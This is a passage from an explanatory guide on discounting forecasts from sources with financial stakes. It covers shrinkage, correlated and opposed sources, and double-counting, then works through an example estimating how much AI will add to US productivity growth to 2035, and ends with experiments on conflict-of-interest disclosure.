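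#### When shrinkage misleads

The formula gives the same weight to a wild claim as to a moderate one. A claim of 10 points a year from the bank would raise the estimate to an absurd 3.9. A claim that far from the baseline is evidence that the bias is much larger than you assumed. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) finds that shrinkage methods can perform poorly when bias is large, and proposes borrowing from other evidence only when there is reason to believe its bias is small. With a claim of 10 points, it's better to return to the likelihood ratio and ask whether the bank would have published that number regardless of the truth.

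The derivation also assumes that errors in the baseline are unrelated to errors in the claim. If you and the bank relied on the same trial of a coding assistant, any error in that trial affects both numbers, and the bank's claim deserves less weight than the formula gives it.

### Sources with a long record

When a source has forecast the same quantity many times, its own record can replace most of these judgements. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed regressing outcomes on forecasts:

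outcome = a + k × forecast + error

An unbiased source has a = 0 and k = 1. If k is below 1, the source's high forecasts need a larger cut than its low ones.

The stock analysts' forecasts around share offerings show why an average error isn't enough to set a discount. The analysts forecast earnings growth of 16.2% a year, and the companies achieved 5.7%. Subtracting 10.5 points from every forecast fits those averages, but so does multiplying by 0.35. For a company with a forecast of 25%, subtraction gives 14.5% and multiplication gives 8.8%. For one with a forecast of 10%, they give −0.5% and 3.5%.

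Comparing individual forecasts with their outcomes can show which is closer. If that comparison gave a = 1.6 and k = 0.25, a forecast of 25% would become 7.9% and one of 10% would become 4.1%. These values are invented, but they fit the analysts' averages too.

No source has a long enough record on AI's effect on GDP for this method. The method suits repeated short-term forecasts, such as next year's capital spending, but still assumes that the source's bias stays the same. In simulations, *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) found that weights based only on past performance adapted less well when experts' biases changed over time.

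A shorter record can still help if errors persist from year to year. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows that correcting a combined forecast for its own recent errors can improve accuracy more than combining the forecasts did. For example, data-centre spending in 2024 was 1.30 times Wall Street's forecast. Multiplying the 2025 forecast of $289 billion by 1.30 gives $376 billion, much closer to the actual $416 billion. Spending in 2025 was 1.44 times the forecast, and multiplying the 2026 forecast of $527 billion by 1.44 gives $759 billion, compared with an outcome of about $777 billion. The same rule will greatly overestimate spending in the first year that the boom slows.

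### Several sources at once

Suppose four banks publish estimates instead of one, and the estimates average 1.5 points. Each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, but the banks all earn money from the AI boom, so their estimates have the same bias. Averaging the four estimates divides the noise variance by four, from 0.16 to 0.04, but leaves the variance of the shared bias at 0.25.

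| Evidence | Weight | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Four banks with a shared bias | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any number of banks with a shared bias | 0.50 at most | 0.75 at most | 0.35 at least |
| Four banks, wrongly treated as independent | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

Three more banks add only 0.04 points to the estimate. Treating them as independent would add four times as much and make the forecaster far too confident.

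Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent sources a group is worth:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For the banks, ρ is the shared variance divided by the total, 0.25 ÷ 0.41 = 0.61, so four banks count as 1.4 independent sources. Adding more banks can't raise this above 1 ÷ ρ, or 1.6.

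This limit has long been known. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) derived a similar limit on how much medical researchers can learn from any number of flawed trials.

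Changing the weights on the four banks can't remove the bias they share. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out that any weighted average leaves this bias unchanged, so the forecaster has to subtract it separately. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that negative weights on some sources can cancel shared errors, but that such weights can be unstable.

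Weighting sources is useful when they differ in accuracy. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), John Bates and Clive Granger recommended in 1969 first correcting each source for its average bias, then giving more weight to those with smaller errors. If one source's squared errors over recent periods add up to 1 and another's add up to 3, the more accurate source gets three-quarters of the weight. In a 1978 study cited in the book, most of the improvement from combining forecasts came from the first two or three.

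Noise also tends to inflate the highest of the four estimates, just as it inflates the best result from a vendor's pilots. On average, the highest estimate is too high by about one standard deviation of noise, or 0.4 points here. A reader who sees only the most optimistic bank's figure should subtract this 0.4 points as well as the bias.

#### Sources that copy one another

A reader can count sources properly by tracing each number to its data, method and main assumptions, grouping reports with the same origin, and using only the original estimate from each group. For example, the Bank for International Settlements' productivity assumption belongs in Goldman's group, and the three low estimates that share the computer vision study belong in another.

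Some reports borrow a number but also check it. If you think two reports' errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they count as 2 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.1, independent sources. If you can't guess even a rough correlation, you can calculate the answer once with the reports as separate sources and once with them as a single source to see whether the difference matters.

#### Sources with opposed stakes

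Adding a short seller's claim to a bank's can help more than adding claims from any number of other banks. Suppose the short seller is as noisy as a bank and usually 0.5 points too low, and its bias has the same standard deviation of 0.5. If the two biases are unrelated, averaging the two corrected claims leaves an error variance of 0.41 ÷ 2, or 0.205. That average gets a weight of 0.55, compared with at most 0.50 for an average of banks alone.

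The gain would be larger if whatever made the bank exaggerate more also made the short seller exaggerate more in the opposite direction, by the same amount. The biases would then cancel, leaving only noise, and the weight would be 0.76.

Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* reached a similar conclusion for experts who choose their words strategically. But *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* finds that inviting both sides can lead each expert to do less research, so a decision-maker can sometimes do better with just one biased expert. This problem matters less for AI forecasts that banks and short sellers have already published, because the research is done.

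The midpoint between two opponents can also be wrong. One may be far more biased than the other, and if each would make the same claim whatever the facts, their likelihood ratios are 1 and their claims add no information, however they are averaged. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives optimal rules for combining reports from truthful experts with reports from others who may say anything, but the rules are optimal only while the share of untruthful experts stays below a limit.

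### Choosing the inputs when data are thin

For most claims about AI, nobody has measured the source's bias, but a forecaster can still estimate a range for it. If you see a 10% chance that the bias is below −0.1 points and a 10% chance that it is above 1.1, your 80% range is 1.2 points wide and its midpoint is 0.5. An 80% range spans about 2.56 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.2 ÷ 2.56, or about 0.5 points.

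There are ways to anchor each input:

- For expected bias, compare interested and disinterested forecasts of the same quantity, after putting them in the same units. Part of the gap may be knowledge rather than bias, so the whole gap is usually too much to subtract.
- For noise, look at how much sources with the same stake disagree with one another.
- For the baseline's standard deviation, look at the range of estimates from people without a financial stake, and widen it if they share data or assumptions.

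Where some data exist, it's best to combine them with judgement. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* recommends showing experts the biases measured in similar studies before asking them about the bias in a particular study. The 39% discount for conflicts of interest measures readers' distrust, so it isn't suitable for estimating expected bias.

The next step is to change the inputs and see how much the estimate changes. In the example with one bank, doubling the standard deviation of the bias to 1.0 lowers the estimate from 0.69 to 0.59, and halving it raises the estimate to 0.76. These assumptions reflect very different opinions about the bank, but the resulting estimates differ by less than 0.2 points.

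HM Treasury has too little data to recommend an adjustment for exaggerated benefits, so it tells officials to calculate how far the benefits could fall short before a project stopped being worthwhile. A forecaster can do the same. Suppose an investment makes sense only if AI adds at least 0.6 points a year. With the weight still at 0.38, the estimate stays above 0.6 unless the expected bias is more than about 0.74 points. The forecaster then only has to judge whether the bias is likely to be that large.

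### Discounting the same flaw twice

Suppose a civil engineering project will cost £100 million, and officials add the standard uplift of 66%. They later find a £30 million risk and spend £10 million to prevent it. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) then reduces the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, because it was partly there to cover such risks. The total is £146 million (£110 million plus £36 million). Leaving the uplift unchanged would give £176 million and count the same risk twice. Under the Department for Transport's stricter rule, planners should both list individual risks and calculate an uplift, but may use only one of the two in the reported cost.

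Slow adoption is the easiest factor to count twice when you discount a claim about AI. Suppose a consultancy's $1 trillion forecast assumes widespread adoption, and you multiply it by 0.6 because you expect fewer firms to adopt. If you then multiply by 0.5 because earlier technologies reached half their forecasts, you get $300 billion. But slow adoption was one of the main reasons those technologies fell short, so the 0.5 already includes it. If slow adoption caused three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, as McKinsey's breakdown for the Internet of Things roughly suggests, the other causes account for a factor of only 0.84 (0.5^0.25). The discounted forecast is then $1 trillion × 0.6 × 0.84, or about $500 billion.

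Correcting both an input and the total for one bias is another form of the same mistake. Aghion and Bunel's estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.56 points a year without the GitHub trial. Subtracting more because GitHub sells the product would discount for GitHub's stake twice. A regression on past forecasts already includes shrinkage, so the source's unreliability isn't a reason to shrink the result again.

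Published adjustments can also confuse readers who don't know what they measure. *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that an uplift of 20% doesn't mean planners underestimated costs by 20%, because the comparison behind it left out money already set aside for unexpected costs. With uplifts and that allowance included, costs rose by only 7% on average as projects moved through the planning stages.

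The claim itself is just as easy to count twice. Someone who chose a baseline of 0.5 points after reading a famous bank's report has already moved towards the bank's figure, and applying the formula would move the baseline towards it again. The best protection is to write down the baseline before reading the claim. If it's too late for that, the alternative is to build the baseline only from sources that don't depend on the bank.

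### Why the upper tail should usually survive

The bank example ended with an estimate of 0.69 points and a standard deviation of 0.39. Under a normal distribution, the chance that AI will add 2 points a year or more is then less than 1 in 2,000. Yet Moll and Imas, who think double-digit growth very unlikely, regard an extra 2 to 3 points as a reasonable baseline. The calculation gives far too little probability to extreme outcomes, even if its central estimate is sensible.

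The problem is the bell curve, which gives very large effects almost no probability from the start. It is better to put them in a separate scenario. Suppose you give a 90% chance to the ordinary case above and a 10% chance to one in which AI can do most office work and adds about 3 points a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of 2 points or more rises to 7.5%, and the average effect rises from 0.69 to 0.92. Adding the scenario changes the average more than the bank's claim did.

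A biased claim can raise the probability of that scenario or leave it unchanged, but it shouldn't normally lower it. If the bank would publish an exciting report whether or not AI is about to transform the economy, the probability stays at 10%. If you think the report is twice as likely when it is, the probability rises to 18%. Discounting the report removes its support for a large effect, but not your earlier reasons for thinking one possible.

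HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes, and Flyvbjerg concedes that reference classes may miss anything without a precedent. No one could have predicted mobile phones from a reference class made up of the metaverse and the Internet of Things.

There can be good economic reasons to rule out a very large effect, such as too little time for firms to adopt the technology before the predicted date, or too little electricity to run it. These reasons would be just as strong if the person making the claim had no financial stake in it.

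## A worked example: AI and US productivity growth to 2035

Suppose a pension fund asks in December 2026 how many percentage points AI will add to average annual US labour productivity growth from 2026 to 2035, compared with an economy without AI. In the tables below, E marks a number that comes from evidence and J marks a judgement that another forecaster could reasonably change.

The forecaster considers two cases. In the ordinary case, AI keeps improving and spreads about as fast as earlier technologies did. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work early enough to affect productivity growth before 2035.

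### The baseline

Four sources have little to gain from a high or low answer. Three of them estimate TFP, and the forecaster multiplies their estimates by 1.5 to get labour productivity. *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD economists' first paper on the subject, has roughly the same ratio, with TFP gains of 0.25 to 0.6 points corresponding to labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

| Source | Published figure (E) | Labour productivity, points a year |
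|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, February 2026 | TFP grows 0.1 points a year faster | 0.15 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.22 |
| OECD economists, 2026 update | TFP grows 0.3 to 0.9 points a year faster | 0.90 (midpoint) |
| Surveyed economists, 2025–26 | Productivity growth under each scenario | 0.47 (partly J) |

The first figure comes from Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. The second is an average over years that differ a lot. The Penn Wharton Budget Model has AI adding 0.01 points in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030, with a peak of about 0.2 soon afterwards. The model leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research, so its estimate may be too low. The OECD midpoint may be too high. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) quotes the OECD's own comparison with labour productivity in the G7 countries, which grew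 by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' median forecast for labour productivity growth up to 2030 was 2.0% a year if AI progress is slow and 2.5% if it is moderate. For 2050, the figures were 2.0% and 3.0%. Drawing a straight line between the two dates gives a gap of about 0.59 percentage points for 2026 to 2035. Leaving out rapid progress, the economists gave moderate progress a 55% chance. Weighting the gap by that chance gives 0.32 points (0.55 × 0.59). The forecaster then adds 0.15 (J) because AI contributes to growth even when progress is slow, which brings the total to 0.47 points.

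The survey's scenario forecasts are probably better evidence about AI than its overall forecast, because economists had to consider AI to answer them. Weighting the three scenario forecasts by the economists' own probabilities gives 2.4% for 2030. Their median overall forecast was 2.0%, the same as in the slow scenario, which would imply that AI's expected effect is nil. The two figures can differ because medians don't have to add up the way averages do, and the typical economist may also have answered the overall question by looking at past growth.

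The four estimates average 0.44 points, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The forecaster raises the standard deviation to 0.40 (J) because the OECD and Penn Wharton estimates both start from Acemoglu's method and could share its faults.

A baseline this low would be hard to defend if AI were already adding a lot to productivity growth, as some people think it is. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), pointed out that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". BNP Paribas' *United States* (2026) credits the national acceleration more to past investment and to changes such as remote working than to AI. Brown's example comes from the industry that uses AI most, so it is weak evidence about other industries, and the forecaster leaves the baseline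 unchanged.

### Four interested claims

| Claim | Restated, points a year | Stake | Credibility tests | Expected bias (J) | Noise, standard deviation (J) | Corrected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 0.75 (partly J) | Fees and trading | No start date or liability; the bank later published less | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 0.35 (E) | Sales of advice | A wide range, with no probabilities | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
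| Anthropic's economists, January 2026 | 1.1 (E) | Capital and customers | Private data, no control group; they cut their own figure | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 8 to 13 (E) | Capital and customers | "Could", so it can't be proved wrong | – | – | – | 0 |

The baseline has the remaining weight of 0.48.

Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points a year applies to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. According to Cunningham's notes on the report, earlier productivity booms began when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI, by the official count. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, though only about 13% of working-age adults use it every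 day. If half of firms have adopted AI by the end of 2030 (J), five of Goldman's ten years fall within the period to 2035, and the average over that period is 0.75 points a year. If they have adopted it by the end of 2028, the average is 1.05. The choice of start date therefore changes the claim by more than the whole correction for bias.

The bias of 0.25 is based on the bank's own later work. Its economists expected AI to be adding 0.4 points to US growth by 2034, which implies an average of perhaps 0.25 over the decade. The corrected figure of 0.50 is halfway between that average and 0.75. Halving the 0.75 because past technologies reached half of what banks predicted would count slow adoption twice.

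McKinsey's estimate of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year, with a midpoint of 0.35, covers generative AI only. The range already allows for slow adoption, so the forecaster subtracts only about a seventh of the claim, for the part of the usual shortfall that had other causes. Although McKinsey has a financial stake, its claim lowers the forecaster's overall estimate. The forecaster doesn't give it extra weight as a statement against interest, because McKinsey promoted its $4.4 trillion figure rather than this one.

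**Anthropic's economists** estimated from Claude conversations that AI would add 1.8 points a year to productivity growth, or 1.0 to 1.2 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. The best evidence on the estimate's bias also comes from Anthropic. The conversation study implied that people finish tasks about five times as fast with Claude. In their scenarios paper, Korinek and colleagues assume, based on field trials and leading firms, that AI currently makes people 35% to 57% more productive on the tasks where they use it. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of the gain implied by the conversation study. A quarter of 1.8 is 0.45. Taking a quarter of 1.1, the midpoint of the adjusted range, would probably be too harsh, since the allowance for failed tasks and the field trials partly correct the same error. The forecaster instead subtracts 0.5 from 1.1 for bias, which leaves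 0.6.

The economists also seem willing to say that a better model isn't enough to change the economy. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anton Korinek said that even an extremely capable AI would have no economic effect if people didn't use it. His saying so makes shading a little less likely, but it isn't evidence against selection.

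**Dario Amodei's** claim of 8 to 13 points is so far from the baseline that it would distort an average, so it has no weight in the ordinary case. It belongs with the rapid case, where the question is whether his making the claim is evidence that rapid progress is more likely. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) quotes Bill Gates as saying, "We won’t need humans for most things in 10 years with AI", which gives a date but, unlike Amodei's claim, no economic quantity to restate.

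#### Claims left out because they share a source

This example excludes a fifth claim, the Bank for International Settlements' 1.5 points, because it rests partly on Goldman's. It also excludes the 2023 paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, because Korinek now leads Anthropic's scenario work. Korinek and colleagues compare their middle scenario to the bank and consultancy forecasts of 2023, but the resemblance is not confirmation, because they chose the scenario's inputs only to illustrate a possibility.

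### Calculating the ordinary case

The three corrected claims are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60. Their average, weighted toward the less noisy claims, is 0.45, with a noise variance of 0.061. All three companies gain when people believe in AI, so the forecaster may have underestimated the bias of all three at once. To allow for that, the forecaster adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.3 (J), which increases the variance by 0.09.

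weight on the three claims = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.061) = 0.52

estimate = 0.48 × 0.44 + 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.44

Interested parties get more than half the weight because the baseline isn't very reliable either. The estimates from the four disinterested sources differ by a factor of six.

The final estimate matches the baseline to two decimal places. This is partly luck, since different assumptions about bias would have moved the estimate by about a tenth of a point. The claims do narrow the range. If their errors were unrelated to the baseline's, the standard deviation would fall from 0.40 to 0.28. But several of these estimates use the same formula and some of the same trials, so the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.3 (J), which gives a standard deviation of 0.32.

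A bell curve for the ordinary case gives an 8% chance that AI lowers productivity growth. That is probably a little high for a whole decade, but not absurd. According to Asia Business Daily, Christina McElheran of the University of Toronto said at the American Economic Association's January 2026 meeting that heavy users of AI first see productivity fall by about 1.3%, and gain only after a transition period.

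### The rapid case

#### How likely is it?

The surveyed economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14% on average. Another figure in circulation, 23%, comes from a separate panel of experts. It is the share of the panel that the average expert expected to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, which isn't the same as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report after readers objected.

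The forecaster raises the 14% to 20% (J) for two reasons. First, Karger and colleagues note that in February 2026 the same panel gave rapid progress higher odds than their own respondents had. Second, the period runs to 2035, so progress that arrives in 2031 or 2032 still counts, though it has less time to raise the average.

A larger increase would be hard to justify, because the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory.

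#### How large would the effect be?

| Source | What it implies in the rapid case |
|---|---|
| Surveyed economists | About 1.5 points a year for 2026–35 (partly J) |
| Surveyed AI professionals | Productivity growth of 5.0% a year by 2050 (E) |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | GDP growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a 10% chance of 10% or more (E) |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | About 3.8 points a year, if AI added nothing after the start of 2030 |
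| Amodei | 8 to 13 points a year (E) |

The economists' figure uses the same interpolation as before. The panel's figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Anthropic's scenario has to be converted from GDP to productivity, because GDP growth understates productivity growth when people lose their jobs. In that scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%. So 8.4% fewer people are working, and output per worker is 45% higher (1.324 ÷ 0.916). Spread over ten years, that is 3.8% a year.

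The forecaster chooses a median of 2 points a year and a 10% chance of more than 5 (both J). The median is above the economists' 1.5 because the AI professionals and the panel expect more, and because the survey displayed past growth rates, which may have held answers down. A lognormal curve suits this case better than a bell curve, since the effect could be several times the median but is very unlikely to be negative. The standard deviation of the effect's logarithm is ln(5 ÷ 2) ÷ 1.28, or about 0.715, which gives an average effect of 2.6 points.

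#### What Amodei's figure adds

If the forecaster halves Amodei's 8 to 13 points to allow for his stake, the result, 4 to 6.5 points, still has no probability attached. Halving adjusts for any exaggeration of the boom's size, but doesn't show how likely a boom is.

For the second one, the likelihood ratio is the right tool. If the chance that Amodei would say this is 0.9 when rapid progress is coming and 0.8 when it isn't (J), the ratio is 1.1 and the 20% becomes 22%. That change is smaller than the uncertainty in the 20%, so the forecaster ignores it. Someone who dismissed everything Amodei has said would also have 20%, because the number came from the survey and the forecaster's judgement.

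### Combining the two cases

The chance that AI adds more than any given amount is

0.8 × (chance in the ordinary case) + 0.2 × (chance in the rapid case)

| AI adds more than | From the ordinary case | From the rapid case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 3% | 17% | 20% |
| 1.5 points | 0.04% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 points | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 points | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

**The median estimate is that AI adds 0.54 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, with an 80% range of 0.07 to 2.0.** At the median, American workers would be about 5.5% more productive by 2035 than they would have been without AI, with a range from under 1% to about 22%. The average is 0.87 points a year, and three-fifths of it comes from the rapid case. A fund adding up expected returns should use the average.

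The median passes a rough check against history. Korinek and colleagues assume that productivity would grow by about 1.7% a year without AI. Adding 0.54 points gives 2.2%, close to the American average of 2.3% that ITIF reports for 1947 to 2007. The central forecast is therefore a large change from the 2010s, but it would return growth to its post-war rate.

### Which choices matter

| Change | Median | 80% range | Average |
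|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.07 to 2.0 | 0.87 |
| No discount on the three weighted claims | 0.68 | 0.34 to 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Discount twice as large | 0.49 | −0.06 to 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Interested claims ignored | 0.55 | −0.02 to 2.0 | 0.87 |
| Rapid progress 14% likely, as economists said | 0.51 | 0.06 to 1.4 | 0.74 |
| Rapid progress 40% likely | 0.70 | 0.13 to 3.2 | 1.30 |

In the "no discount" case, the forecaster is certain that there is no bias and subtracts nothing for it, but still allows for noise. Doubling the discount doubles both the expected biases and the uncertainty about them.

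Doubling the chance of rapid progress changes the result most. Compared with removing the discount, it raises the median slightly more and the average three times as much. It also raises the top of the range by more than a point, whereas no treatment of the bank, the consultancy or the laboratory's economists changes the top. With rapid progress at 20%, half of the rapid case lies above the 90th percentile, so the top of the range is the rapid case's median. A forecaster who used the economists' 1.5 points instead of 2 would get a top of about 1.5.

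Removing the discount has the largest effect at the bottom of the range, which rises from 0.07 to 0.34. That matters to anyone whose plan fails if AI does little. Most other users will improve the forecast more by spending their time on the odds of rapid progress than on Goldman's fees.

### The quick version

Many claims don't deserve this much work. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Five lines are enough:

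1. **Restate it.** The official US unemployment rate reaches 10% in at least one month before June 2030.
2. **Set a baseline.** Economists' median forecast for 2030 was 5%, or 6% with rapid progress, and 10% is about two standard deviations above that, so start at 3% and raise it to 5% because an ordinary recession would also count (J).
3. **Judge the speaker.** People dispute whether the warning helps or hurts Anthropic, so put the chance that he would give it at 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, a ratio of 1.5 (J).
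4. **Calculate.** Odds of 0.053 × 1.5 = 0.079, which is a probability of 7%.
5. **Try another ratio.** A ratio of 1 gives 5% and a ratio of 3 gives 14%, so the event is unlikely but worth insuring against whichever is right.

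## Errors in discounting, and how to keep score

The pension fund's forecast depended on one person's judgement of how biased each source was. People make predictable errors in such judgements, and forecasters who keep records can find out which ones they tend to make.

### Discounting too little

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 students value six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Some estimators whose adviser was paid for high guesses saw a note in large bold type explaining this, and others saw no note. Cain's dissertation of the same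 title has the full results.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

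Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but it widened the gap between suggestion and guess by less than $2.50. The researchers think advisers exaggerated more because the estimators had been warned, or to offset an expected discount.

The jars held $18.16 on average, so the estimators who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right as a group. This was an accident, because even honest advisers undervalued the coins and the exaggeration offset that. Individual guesses were still further from the truth with disclosure than without it.

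People correct too little partly because a number influences them even when they know they should ignore it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate the population of the United States, which was 281 million at the time, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that whoever suggested the figure wanted a high answer, or a low one. The students' estimates were biased towards the figure they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference.

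Later experiments on disclosure had mixed results. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the coin-jar task online, using the average advice from the original experiment, and found that errors were 34% larger with disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) published a house-price version in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. When Sunita Sah replicated it in 2019, disclosure again made advisers exaggerate more, but it had little or no effect on listeners' estimates. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deception and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

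Reputation may matter more than disclosure. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers valued two jars and earned an extra 50 cents whenever a client chose jar A. Clients rated advisers out of five stars and could pick them by rating. The advisers showed no systematic bias towards jar A until the experimenters disclosed the bonus.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. In several of them, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who gave an estimate outside it was plainly lying, and listeners or the experimental system could punish them. A forecast of GDP in 2035 leaves far more room for honest mistakes, so those results are a poor guide to claims about AI. A reader who finds a disclosure in a bank's report should therefore still apply the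 full discount, rather than reduce it because the bank disclosed its interest.

Real investors also correct too little. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004; journal version 2007) compared small and large trades in New York shares after analysts' recommendations, fewer than 5% of which were to sell.

| Analyst with no underwriting tie writes | Large traders | Small traders |
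|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No clear reaction |

Large traders discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares, while small traders ignored the underwriting. Following the recommendations literally for a year returned 17.8% less than the market when they came from underwriters' analysts, and 4.5% less when they came from other analysts.

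Small traders may not have known which banks were underwriters, but they could have seen that analysts almost never said "sell". They also showed no special response to brokers that never did any underwriting. The blog Overcoming Bias proposed that everyone else follow the large traders' example by reading "strong buy" as buy, "buy" as hold and "hold" as sell, and by going one step lower still when the analyst works for an underwriter.

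Experts don't always correct for conflicts of interest either. Maderer (2019), in the Carnegie Mellon news story *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*, describes a study in which journal reviewers rated papers about the same whether or not they saw the authors' disclosures.

### Discounting too much

A financial stake doesn't make a claim false, and the work that creates the stake often gives people knowledge of the subject too, as it did for analysts at investment banks and people in the solar industry.

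Robertson's results suggest that a warning can do harm for this reason. Disclosure seemed to hurt people in most situations where the conflicted advice wasn't biased, because they moved away from a good estimate. It helped when people could also consult an unbiased adviser, and access to one had the strongest influence on how well they did. A forecaster may gain more from an hour spent finding a second source than from an hour spent refining the discount on the first.

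Unnecessary suspicion also hurts advisers. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They call the resulting damage to the adviser's relationship with the advisee the "disclosure penalty". Good forecasters with a stake have less reason to be careful if they lose as much trust as bad ones.

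### Testimony and argument

When a bank's chief economist says that AI will add 1.5 points to growth and gives no reasons, the claim is testimony, and its value depends on what the economist knows and wants. If the economist instead gets the figure by multiplying four published numbers, you can look up the numbers and check the multiplication. Whether the multiplication is correct doesn't depend on who did it or what they stand to gain.

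Most reports mix the two. Suppose a consultancy claims that AI could save American insurers $6.3 billion a year (the numbers here are invented). It multiplies 300,000 claims staff by $70,000 in pay and by 30%, the share of staff time it says AI saved its own clients. Anyone can check the headcount and the pay against official statistics. The 30% is testimony, because only the consultancy has seen the client data. As with the GitHub trial in Aghion and Bunel's estimate, only that input needs a discount. If you think 20% is more likely, the saving is $4.2 billion.

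Readers already make this distinction to some extent. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, learning that a study of ride-sharing used public data raised trust by 4%. Learning that it used a company's private data lowered trust by 27% if the result favoured the industry and by 13% if it didn't.

The stake still matters a little when you can check every step, because a bank can give sound reasons to expect fast growth and leave out a shortage of electricity that could slow it. And if you don't have the skill to spot a mistake in an economic model, your failure to find one is little evidence that the model is right, so you are still relying on testimony.

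### Uneven suspicion

People can apply a reasonable discount to the wrong claims. In the ride-sharing example, the most left-wing of the leading economists placed less trust in a result that favoured the industry, even after learning that the data were public. They had no conflict of interest to correct for, so they were presumably discounting the result because of its conclusion.

Economists also discount conflicted work less when it comes from their own field. In the survey's merger example, where the author had been a company's paid expert witness, trust fell by 39% among finance specialists but by only 23% among specialists in industrial competition, who are likely to get such work.

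Before they heard about the conflict, specialists did not trust findings in their own field less than outsiders did. Competition specialists rated their trust in the finding that a merger helped consumers at 2.56 out of 4, compared with 2.15 for finance specialists. If specialists were less surprised by a conflict because they expected more of them in their own field, their initial trust should have been lower. Barrios and colleagues conclude that each group underestimates its colleagues' bias. Each group may instead know its own field well enough to see that the conflict does little harm, in which case outsiders are too harsh. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, someone who works at a bank, a university or an AI laboratory should expect to be more lenient towards colleagues than an outsider would be.

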